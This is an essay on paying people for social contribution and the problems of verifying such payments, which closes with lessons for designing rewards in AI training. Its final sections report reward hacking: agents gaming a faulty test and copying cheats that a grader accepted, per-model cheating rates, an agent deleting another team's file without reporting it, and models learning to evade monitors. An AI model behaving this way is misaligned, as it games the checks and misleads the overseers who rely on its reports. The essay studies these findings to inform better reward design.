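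The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Much of the $325 billion in savings would therefore come from covering fewer people. How much of that money should never have been spent depends on how many of the 5.3 million met the requirement or were exempt. If the proportion were similar to that in Arkansas, most of the savings would come from dropping people the law meant to keep covered.

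Strict checks are better justified where a false claim directly takes something from an honest participant, as in India's public works, where jobs and money are limited. Medicaid has no fixed number of places, so a person who wrongly keeps coverage costs taxpayers money but doesn't take someone else's place.

The need for public consent is also a reason to publish both kinds of error. Programs commonly audit the claims they pay but seldom the ones they refuse. Nebraska could phone a random sample of 200 people it removed and ask what they were doing in the months before they lost coverage. If half had met the requirement or qualified for an exemption, the true share among everyone removed would probably be between 43 and 57 percent. That is precise enough for voters to see who is losing coverage and for the state to decide whether to fix its letters.

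## Paying for social contribution in an economy with AI

If AI takes over much of today's paid work, governments may need another way to give people an income. Some economists and technologists have proposed paying people for contributions to society, including those that employers don't pay for. Such a program would have to pay enough to live on and verify the activities of millions of people, many of them at home.

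### What the proposals would pay for

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in the 1990s. Every adult who contributed to society would receive a basic income, whatever they earned or owned. Paid work, looking for work, approved education, approved volunteering and care for young, elderly or disabled dependants would all count as contributions. People too ill or disabled to work would also qualify. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) quotes Atkinson's description of the condition as "a wider definition of social contribution". Atkinson was sympathetic to an income with no such condition but doubted that voters would accept one.

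Atkinson first estimated that only 1 percent of people would not receive a participation income, according to the Earthbound Report's *What is a participation income?* (2016). Malcolm Torry, a British supporter of basic income, recalls Atkinson privately admitting in 1992 that the scheme might be impossible to administer, according to BIEN, an international basic income network. Atkinson still included the idea in his last book.

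Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google China, proposed a social investment stipend for an economy with AI. It would be a government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education, according to Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract*. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee argues that most displaced workers would not know how to use an unconditional payment to secure their future, and that people need to feel their lives have meaning. The stipend is meant to give them a role as well as money.

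Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination for US president, proposed digital social credits for volunteering and helping neighbours. Each town would decide what earned credits, and the federal government would run the system and reward people who had high totals, according to Brown Political Review. After critics compared the idea to China's social credit system, Yang's campaign chairman said it had no punishments and was "much more akin to time banking", as TheBlaze's *Democrat entrepreneur Andrew Yang proposes government-run social credits system akin to China's* (2018) reports.

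Yang also wanted to give every American adult $1,000 a month, "no questions asked", according to Fortune. Someone wrongly refused a social credit would still have that income. Under Atkinson's or Lee's proposal, the same mistake could take away most of a person's income. But like Nanjing's volunteer stars, Yang's rewards for high totals could tempt friends to record false hours for each other.

### Bus trips and climate pledges in South Korea

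South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, has tried both kinds of payment. As governor, Lee Jae-myung, now the country's president, introduced an unconditional payment for 24-year-olds. His successor, Kim Dong-yeon, preferred what he called opportunity income, which pays people who create social value that the market doesn't reward. The province has interpreted social value broadly. One scheme paid people with severe disabilities to exercise and record it on a smartwatch, on the reasoning that better health would reduce the cost of their care.

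The largest scheme began in July 2024 and paid residents aged seven and over for 16 climate-friendly actions, such as walking, cycling and taking public transport. An app collected evidence from transit cards and phone sensors, so participants didn't have to file claims. By the end of 2025, 1.74 million people had joined and recorded 160.9 million actions, for which they received about $21 million in local currency. These figures come from the OECD's *Climate Action Opportunity Income*, which presents the province's own account.

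That is about 13 cents an action, or $12 a person over 18 months. The province lists difficulties such as older people struggling to prove their residence and app outages interrupting recording, but not gaming. A resident could probably earn walking rewards by attaching a phone to a dog, but the money would hardly be worth the effort. We can therefore infer little from the absence of reported fraud about what people would do for $1,000 a month.

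A bigger concern is that the scheme may pay people for things they would have done anyway. The province estimates that it prevented 415,000 tonnes of emissions, which would put the cost at a reasonable $51 a tonne. It calculated this from the number of recorded actions and national emission factors, and it reports no comparison with people who weren't paid. The estimate therefore appears to include trips by commuters who took the bus every day before the app existed. If only one in ten actions happened because of the payments, the cost would be about $510 a tonne. In a survey of 97,000 participants, 90 percent said they had adopted more climate-friendly behaviour, but people who are paid for such behaviour may misjudge what they would have done otherwise.

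Gyeonggi Province's climate action app passed 2 million members in June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Province's Climate Action Opportunity Income App Surpasses 2 Million Users* (2026). The province, short of revenue and borrowing heavily, is now abolishing the payments, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘빚내서’ 버티는 경기도…‘기후행동 기회소득’은 폐지* (2026).

The national government has started its own platform, which pays 1,000 won (about 70 cents) to anyone who declares themselves a climate citizen, according to 이데일리's *정부, ‘천만 기후시민’ 프로젝트…“기후시민 선언만 해도 1000원 받아요”* (2026). Declarations are easy to verify, and 10 million of them would cost only about $7 million. But a declaration reduces emissions only if the person then changes their behavior.

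Gyeonggi also commissioned a study of opportunity income for child care, which is much harder to measure than bus trips. Seoul Shinmun's *고은정 경기도의원 “道 연구용역 부실 관리 질타* (2026) reports a provincial councillor's complaint in June that 41 percent of the study's budget had been set aside for one short-term assistant, who left partway through and was not replaced for months.

### The trilemma of participation income

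Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue that a participation income can't be inclusive, demanding and easy to administer all at once. They begin with the problem of writing the rule and compare three versions of it.

A short rule might require ten hours a week of employment, study, volunteering for a charity, or care for a dependent parent, child or spouse. Claimants and officials could understand it, but it would exclude a woman who spends 30 hours a week looking after a disabled neighbour. It would also encourage people to set up charities just to certify hours, as the Illinois florist did for offenders.

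A broad rule could pay anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". That would cover someone who cares for a neighbour and exclude a fake charity, but officials would have to decide what society values, and two of them might treat the same person differently. A detailed list of approved activities would reduce their discretion, but nobody could foresee every useful activity, and few claimants would understand the whole list.

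Whichever rule it chooses, the government then has to find out who meets it. Employers keep payrolls and colleges keep enrolment records, but no comparable record exists of who cares for whom at home. A government could rely on what carers report, which makes false claims easy, or send inspectors into their homes. De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that it has three options, each of which sacrifices something:

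- It can check everyone strictly, including carers, at great expense and with constant intrusion into people's lives.
- It can count only activities that are easy to check, such as jobs and courses. The program then resembles workfare and leaves out the unpaid contributions it was meant to recognise.
- It can keep the broad definition and seldom enforce it, so that the program becomes an unconditional income in all but name.

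Supporters of unconditional income would prefer lax enforcement, while people who want recipients to contribute would prefer strict checks or a narrow rule. De Wispelaere and Stirton therefore expect the political alliance behind a participation income to collapse once officials start writing the details. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that the cost and intrusiveness of the checks would lead a government either to abandon the program or to make it unconditional. De Wispelaere and Stirton think the government could equally well tighten the rules and end up with workfare.

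Experience since 2007 mostly supports them. In both Gyeonggi's scheme and the new US Medicaid rule, existing data largely determined which contributions counted. Gyeonggi kept its scheme cheap and open to almost everyone by paying only for what phones and transit cards could record. Community service counts in principle under the Medicaid rule, but in Nebraska's first results, nearly everyone who kept coverage through a qualifying activity qualified by passing an income test.

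The trilemma is less severe when less money depends on the condition. Suppose a government pays everyone $900 a month and adds $100 for documented service. A false claim is then worth $100 instead of $1,000, and a wrongly refused volunteer can still buy food, so the government could check claims lightly. People who object to giving $900 to those who contribute nothing would still be dissatisfied, but this plan would probably offend fewer voters than a fully unconditional payment.

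AI could also make strict checks cheaper, but De Wispelaere and Stirton distinguish the government's expenses from the trouble that checks cause claimants. For a few dollars a month, a kitchen camera and software to review the footage might document a daughter's care for her father. This would cost much less than an inspector but be far more intrusive.

### Letting citizens decide what counts

Laruffa, McGann and Murphy, in *Enabling Participation Income for an Eco-Social State*, reply that the trilemma assumes officials must define participation and enforce it with penalties. They want recipients and local officials to agree on activities that the recipients find worthwhile. People would then take part because they wanted to, with little monitoring. The payment would go to people whose own income, rather than their household's, is below a fairly generous limit.

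They point to welfare experiments in the Netherlands, Scotland and Denmark. Recipients in the Dutch cities that relaxed welfare duties could contribute through volunteering, education or care instead, and they reported better wellbeing and more confidence in their abilities than a reference group. A voluntary program in Scotland helped lone parents plan their own route to employment. Thirty percent found paid work, and between 36 and 39 percent reported gains in confidence, self-esteem or health. Six Danish municipalities let recipients and staff negotiate which steps to take.

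The Scottish figures don't show how many parents would have found work without the program. Laruffa and colleagues also acknowledge that all three experiments focused mainly on employment. The experiments took place where local governments already worked closely with charities and other services. But the Dutch results suggest that lax enforcement may achieve more than De Wispelaere and Stirton expected, at least among people who agree to join an experiment.

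Joint decisions are a good way to choose which activities count. Residents are more likely than a ministry to know that an old man on their street needs company. But a residents' panel can't tell whether someone visited him on Tuesday unless it asks him. If the panel also certifies activity, its members gain power over their neighbours' incomes, as the social organisations did in Argentina. It would be safer to let residents draw up the list of activities and have people from outside the area check that they were done.

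McGann and Murphy, in *Income Support in an Eco-Social State*, also defend the condition on principle. They argue that people who share in what others produce should make some effort in return, though the effort need not be a paid job. This view of fairness is reasonable, but it becomes harder to defend when someone who has made the effort fails the check and is denied payment.

### The case for paying without a condition

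An unconditional income doesn't require proof of activity, so nobody can gain by inventing a visit or lose the payment because a supervisor forgot to sign. It also gives no certifier the power to demand a share of the money.

Even with an unconditional income, the government has to confirm that each recipient exists, lives in the country and isn't collecting twice, and it has to stop payments when people die. But these facts change less often than weekly hours of care, and governments already keep records of many of them. De Wispelaere and Stirton add that the government should check whether everyone entitled to the money receives it, which advocates of unconditional income have tended to overlook.

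The main objection to an unconditional income is that it goes to some people who could contribute and choose not to. It also doesn't direct money towards carers. McGann and Murphy cite the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's concern that an unconditional income could reinforce traditional gender roles by leading more women to give up paid work. A participation income that counts care as participation could have the same effect, but it would at least recognise care as work.

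If Atkinson was right that 99 percent of people already qualify for a participation income, the condition can bring new contributions only from the other 1 percent. The condition might also discourage some people from giving up work or study once they had a secure income. This effect could be much larger, and it is the better practical argument for a condition, but nobody has measured it for a payment of this size.

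### When false evidence costs almost nothing

AI changes how hard it is to make a false claim compared with checking one. The best-documented example is from curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices. In 2019 the curl project began paying people who reported security flaws. Reports had to describe a flaw in technical detail, which used to take some skill even when the report was wrong.

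By 2025 anyone could get a chatbot to write a security report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, complained that many reports described flaws that did not exist, sometimes citing code that was not in the program. Each report took three or four members of a small security team between half an hour and three hours each. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, having paid more than $100,000 in rewards.

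AI also helped people write good reports. In the autumn of 2025, one researcher used AI tools to produce a list of suspected problems that led to dozens of fixes. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was writing that worthless reports had almost disappeared and that the project was receiving large numbers of good ones, most of them prepared with AI. The team was still overworked because so many reports now deserved attention.

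The project stopped rewarding people for guessing at about the same time as AI tools became much better at finding flaws, so it is hard to separate the two effects. But the incentive was clearly poor while the bounty lasted. If a false report takes a minute to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1,000, it earns the sender a dollar on average, while the project may need several hours to reject it.

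An income program would be less exposed to this kind of flood because it could limit each identified person to one claim a month, whereas curl accepted any number of reports from anyone. The program would still have trouble judging evidence, because a claimant could submit a fluent diary, a plausible timesheet and ten photographs for a month of service that never happened.

AI-generated images have already appeared in official records of public works. In late 2025, Indian newspapers reported that Khandwa, a district in Madhya Pradesh, had submitted AI-made pictures of water-conservation works, and they questioned a national award the district had won. The authorities acknowledged AI-made pictures on one official website but said the award depended on a different website. The case therefore doesn't establish that anyone won money with a fake image.

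A smaller American case shows that the person meant to receive a service is likely to notice when proof of it is faked. In December 2025 a customer in Austin, Texas, said a driver for the delivery company DoorDash had marked an order as delivered and submitted what looked like an AI-made picture of the food at the customer's door. The customer knew at once that the food hadn't come, and DoorDash removed the driver. A ministry that receives a picture of a village pond doesn't have that direct knowledge unless it asks the villagers.

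### What AI can check, and who hears the appeal

Duplicate detection was one of the most useful checks in India's public works, but it catches cheats only when they reuse old pictures. Someone with an image generator can make a new picture for every claim, which leaves no duplicate to find. As this becomes easier, duplicate detection will probably catch fewer people, so a fall in detected duplicates will not necessarily mean that fraud has fallen.

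AI is also good at reading documents, so it could go beyond simple calendar checks and compare every timesheet with payrolls and the opening hours of the charity named on it. This works best when the records come from people who don't stand to gain from the claim, because a claimant who supplies all the documents could first use another AI system to make them consistent.

The most valuable use of AI may be to call the people who were supposed to receive the help. An automated caller could make thousands of calls at once, so even a scheme as large as Nanjing's time bank could ask about every visit instead of a sample. The call would confuse some older people, and others would refuse to talk to a machine. A dishonest volunteer might also give a number that a friend or a cloned voice would answer. The program should take contact details from its own records and send a person to visit a small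 random sample of recipients.

Letting software refuse payment requires much more caution than letting it ask questions. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud, with penalties of up to four times the money in dispute. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these decisions and found 93 percent were wrong. The system was much cruder than current AI, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But if officials trust a better system more, they may take longer to notice its mistakes.

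Appeals should go to a person who had no part in the refusal and has the authority to pay. That person needs the original evidence and the reason for the decision. Claimants also need the reason, because they can't respond to an unexplained fraud score. AI can help claimants write appeals, but it will probably also increase the number of hopeless ones. Continuing payments until the appeal is decided would cost some money but would stop mistaken refusals from leaving people unable to pay rent.

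Even a good appeals office will miss people who give up, so the program should also recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

### A program for one million people

Suppose a government pays one million people $1,000 a month for an approved contribution, and an audit costs $40. Anyone caught claiming the money without contributing repays that month's $1,000 and a fine of the same amount. As with the smaller claims considered earlier, a fine equal to the claim requires a 50 percent chance of detection to remove the expected gain from cheating. If audits are always right, the government has to audit 500,000 people a month, which costs $20 million, or 2 percent of the $1 billion it pays out.

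Two percent is low compared with many of the programs described so far, mainly because each payment is large. The government still needs about 3,600 auditors if $40 pays for one hour of an auditor's time and each auditor works 140 hours a month. If audits find only four in five false claims, it needs 625,000 audits, which cost $25 million.

On these figures, an unconditional income would cost the government less than a conditional one if fewer than 2 percent of people would fail to qualify for the conditional one. If Atkinson's 1 percent was right, perfect enforcement would save $10 million a month in payments and cost $20 million in audits. If 10 percent of people would contribute nothing without the condition, it would save up to $100 million, easily covering the cost of the audits. Which policy costs less depends on how people would behave without the condition, which is what governments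 know least about.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose 950,000 participants are honest, and auditors check half of them each month and reach the wrong conclusion in 3 percent of those audits. About 14,250 honest people a month would then lose $1,000 and owe another $1,000. If the mistakes were independent, an honest participant would have about a one-in-six chance of being wrongly penalized at least once in a year. If half of those penalized appealed and each appeal took three hours, the government would need about 150 more staff. It could afford them, but the people who didn't appeal would remain wrongly excluded.

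These figures hold only if auditors have a clear fact to check. Now suppose 200,000 of the participants qualify by looking after a relative, and the rule requires good care. Auditors check 100,000 of them a month, and one audit in ten leads to a dispute over quality that requires a home visit and a second opinion. At $600 each, the 10,000 disputes add $6 million, which raises the total cost of auditing from $20 million to $26 million.

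The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the extra money. A father may refuse to wash because he has dementia, and an inspector may wrongly conclude that his daughter neglects him. Suppose inspectors audit half of carers each month, and a failed audit costs a carer $2,000. If they fail 10 percent of the good carers they audit and 60 percent of the neglectful ones, a good carer loses an average of $100 a month and a neglectful one loses $600.

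Neglectful carers would keep an average of $400 of their $1,000 monthly payment, while good carers would keep $900. Good care would therefore pay only $500 more than neglect, compared with $1,000 more if audits were perfect. A higher fine would widen the gap, but it would also take more from good carers whom inspectors had misjudged. Some of those carers might reasonably give up and let the state provide the care, which would cost much more than $1,000 a month.

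### Which activities deserve a metric

A government could pay for some kinds of contribution based on a record, inspect others, and support the rest without trying to measure them.

| Verification | Activities | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Paid work, enrolment on a course, giving blood | Payrolls, college records and donation records |
| Possible at a price | Shifts for a charity, visits to older people outside the family, public works, forest protection | Calls to recipients, unannounced visits, interviews, measurements by an outsider |
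| Better without a metric | Care for one's own family, friendship, favours between neighbours, political activity | None of the activity itself |

Being easy to verify isn't enough reason to pay for an activity. Blood donors may otherwise have given at another drive, and most students would have enrolled without payment. A program should pay for these activities if it aims to increase them and has some evidence that payment does so.

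For charity shifts and visits, a modest payment and regular calls to recipients will usually make more sense than a full income. The payment needs to be large enough to justify the cost of checking, but small enough that false signatures aren't worth selling.

Friendship and political activity are poorly suited to any kind of payment. A paid friend has a reason to stay that the other person may not want them to have, and a government that pays for political activity has to decide which political activities qualify. An unconditional income supports both by giving people time for them.

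Family care deserves more direct support, because carers often give up wages. A government can base the payment on the needs of the person receiving care instead of the carer's performance. Child benefit already works this way in many countries, and Atkinson (2015) proposed a substantial one for every child alongside the participation income. For a disabled adult, the government would have to assess how much help they need and confirm who provides it. It would still have to investigate reports of neglect, as it should for any family, but the carer's income wouldn't depend on a monthly grade.

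## What carries over to the design of rewards for AI systems

Companies that train AI models also have to reward behaviour that they can't fully observe or describe. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, so after enough rounds the model tends to do whatever earned high scores.

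A grader can check the answer to a sum. But nobody can calculate how much a reply helped a worried parent, so developers score a stand-in instead:

- a person's rating of the reply, or their choice between two replies
- a test with a definite result, such as whether a program gives the expected output
- a rubric, which is a written list of things a good reply should do
- the judgment of another model, which often works from a rubric

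Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy measure without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to go in circles, hitting targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

### A contract that doesn't mention the vase

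Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts nobody can verify. Developers can't write a complete reward for much the same reasons.

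Their example is a worker who carries boxes across a room and finds a vase in her path. Suppose she earns $1 a box and would carry two fewer boxes an hour if she walked around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot trained only on the number of boxes gets credit for two more boxes an hour by knocking the vase over. An incomplete contract works only if something outside it, such as law or custom, fills the gaps roughly as the employer would want.

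A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't solve this, because breaking the vase hardly matters if the boxes contain medical supplies for injured people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what the people around them would find acceptable, as a new employee does. Language models have come much closer to doing this since 2018, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. Most would probably recognise that they should avoid the vase, but they may still break it if their training rewards doing so.

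Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use the multitask model to suggest rewarding some easily measured outcomes weakly or not at all. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may learn to cut in on other drivers, because courtesy is much harder to score.

### When more training makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward does harm. In their example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. All four compete for users' limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The total benefit is the plain sum of the four.

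If none of the four can fall below zero, training might go like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because revenue and engagement are low and can be raised with little loss of diversity or well-being. After the midpoint, each further increase in the reward reduces the total benefit. The reward is highest at the end, when the total benefit is lower than before training began.

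Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed reward that omits something people value will eventually leave them worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted value can fall low enough to do serious harm. The proof doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and real training may stop before it does. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed a similar effect in language models. They used a large scoring model in place of human judgment and optimized against smaller models trained to imitate it. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

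One remedy is to change the reward during training. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement bring the most benefit for the attention they use, so designers should reward them. After the midpoint, diversity and well-being bring more, so the designers should stop training or switch the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the reward can guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The designers still have to notice which omitted value now matters most, but they may not need to measure it precisely. Even a rough survey of users could show that well-being was falling.

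### Making real work the best way to score

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) examines when a scoring rule can get people to put in real effort instead of gaming the score. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each.

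If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points and studying earns 2, but if the teacher adds the two scores, studying earns 4 and cheating still earns 3. If points build up at a constant rate, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for one-third to two-thirds of the grade.

If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score, the student can get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No weighting of the two scores can then make studying worthwhile. For each score, we can divide the points from an hour of studying by the points from an hour of gaming. If the two ratios add up to at least 1, some weighting works. The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 in the original example, but only 1/3 + 1/3 here.

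Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the intended effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. A designer who can't find weights that work should therefore look for a different measure, or make gaming harder, instead of trying a more complicated formula.

For a model that writes programs, hidden tests can provide a different measure from the visible ones. Code written just to satisfy the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones, while a correct program passes both. But Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because people learn about a rule from its decisions. Hidden tests have the same weakness when their results feed into training, since the model gradually adapts to whatever they reward. Developers therefore need another set of tests that never affects the reward.

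*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to pass-or-fail decisions, where people put in enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing. A pass mark also increases the reward for cheating when someone is just short of it. If a model's code must pass all ten tests to earn anything, a model whose code passes nine is in the same position as an AmeriCorps member with 1,690 hours, and faking the tenth result earns the whole reward. If each test earned a tenth of the reward, faking one would gain only a tenth, but the model would also earn a lot for code that doesn't quite work.

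### What happens after a grader accepts a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade code that targeted particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. In the team experiments, an automatic check usually labelled a program "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it rejected every honest solution.

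Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the gap to a sentence that only teams had received, which told them any program that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

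Cheating became much more common once agents could see that it had worked. Among agents that saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown these cheats still cheated. The record contained the only kind of program that could pass, so it may have shown agents how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection, but only if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled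 cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the check had accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid did no training, so these experiments show how models respond to the information they are given, not how a reward changes them permanently.

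The response also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94 percent cheating rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work.

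The practical advice is still convincing. Vaid suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Developers could also reward an agent for correctly reporting a broken test, but they would need to check those reports. Otherwise, the agent could earn rewards by declaring every difficult problem faulty.

### Cheating rates by model

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers a wider range of tasks. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

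| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

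Google's models range from 8 to nearly 63 percent, so training a capable model doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But the scores don't show which differences in training or grading were responsible. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as the Claude models. When choosing a model for a particular job, the results from the scenarios closest to that job are more useful than the average.

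Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. That makes a low score more trustworthy than one on a public test, though outsiders are less able to check whether the scenarios are fair.

### Rubrics and graders that are models

Most of the cheating in these studies broke a rule that someone could check. AI developers have a harder job when no answer is simply correct, as with medical advice or companionship for a lonely person. A rubric helps by dividing a vague aim into smaller questions. OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of health advice, in 2025. It covers 5,000 conversations with more than 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians helped write, and a model judges which criteria each reply meets. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

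That is good evidence that a model can apply a detailed rubric to ordinary replies, but weaker evidence that the rubric would make a good training reward, because training favors whatever replies score well. Suppose a rubric for a companion model gives a point each for acknowledging the person's feelings, asking a question and suggesting they call a friend. The model may learn to do all three in every reply, even when someone only wants to know when the next bus comes. Each point is reasonable, but the rubric has no criterion for whether the person wanted any of these things.

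Human raters have weaknesses too. Vaid notes that developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that the resulting models tend to agree with users' views. Officials in Hongqiao worried about a similar problem, "habitual praise" in time-bank reviews, though a volunteer, unlike a model, can't adjust to the tastes of thousands of reviewers at once.

Vaid's AI reviewer shows that model graders can catch clear violations when they can see the code. It rejected all but one of the cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents whose work it judged. A model grading whether a reply was kind has no code to check and no clear violation to look for.

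Graders also need testing before anyone relies on them. Vaid used software to flag possible cheats and language models to check the flags. The models rejected about 22 of every 100 flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the software, fewer than one in 100 in the next six experiments. These rates measure agreement between two automated checks, not agreement with people. The UK's AI Security Institute did compare its cheating monitor with examples that people had identified, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

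### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Like a payment program, a reward for an AI model is based on a proxy that omits things people value. But the two differ in important ways in how gaming arises and what a designer can do about it.

A model in training tries far more approaches than a person could. Suppose a grader has a flaw that a model hits by accident once in 10,000 attempts. A volunteer filling in weekly timesheets would probably never find a flaw that rare. A training run with a million attempts would hit it about 100 times, and each high score would make the behaviour more likely. Developers therefore can't ignore a loophole just because almost nobody would discover it, as a payment program reasonably can.

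Rewards in training also shape what a model is inclined to do. A volunteer who invents an hour had motives before joining the program, and the program loses about one hour's credit. Rewarding a model for a hack makes it more likely to hack again, perhaps on other tasks. Vaid cites several studies, including one from Anthropic in 2025, that suggest reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. InternetUA reports that another Anthropic study, in August 2026, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If these findings hold, a rate of undeserved rewards that would be tolerable in a time bank could be far too high in training.

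Motivation crowding is the nearest human parallel, but payment doesn't always change people's motives, whereas changing the model is the whole purpose of training.

Fines have no direct counterpart either, because a model has no savings or job to lose. A developer can give a detected hack a negative score. Arithmetically, this resembles a fine, but it works by changing the model after the grader has caught the hack. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the penalty will work. Suppose a hack earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses 1 if the grader catches it. As with a fine equal to the claim, a 50 percent detection rate removes the average gain. But if the grader catches one kind of hack only 10 percent of the time, that kind earns an average of 0.8 points, and training will favour it over the others. In a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues that Vaid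 describes, models still hacked after a monitor's verdict was added to the reward, and the monitor became less able to detect the hacking. Developers should therefore keep at least one good check out of the reward and use it only to measure what training has done.

A warning in the instructions is another substitute for a fine. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' ability.

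AI developers can measure additionality, or what a reward changed, much more directly than a program can with a satellite map. They can train two copies of the same model, alter one part of the reward for one copy, and compare the two on the same tasks. However, large training runs are expensive, and a small one may not reveal a hack that only a more capable model would find. Developers also cannot copy the people who use the model, so measuring effects on loneliness or trust still requires studies of people.

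### Designing a reward for a companion model

Despite these differences, several lessons from payment programs still apply to AI systems, with some changes. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to talk with older people by phone.

1. Choose measures that a good conversation improves together and that are hard to game separately. The length of the call is a bad measure on its own, because a model can raise it by making people reluctant to hang up. A rating from the person a week later and an independent reading of the transcript would be harder to satisfy with one trick.
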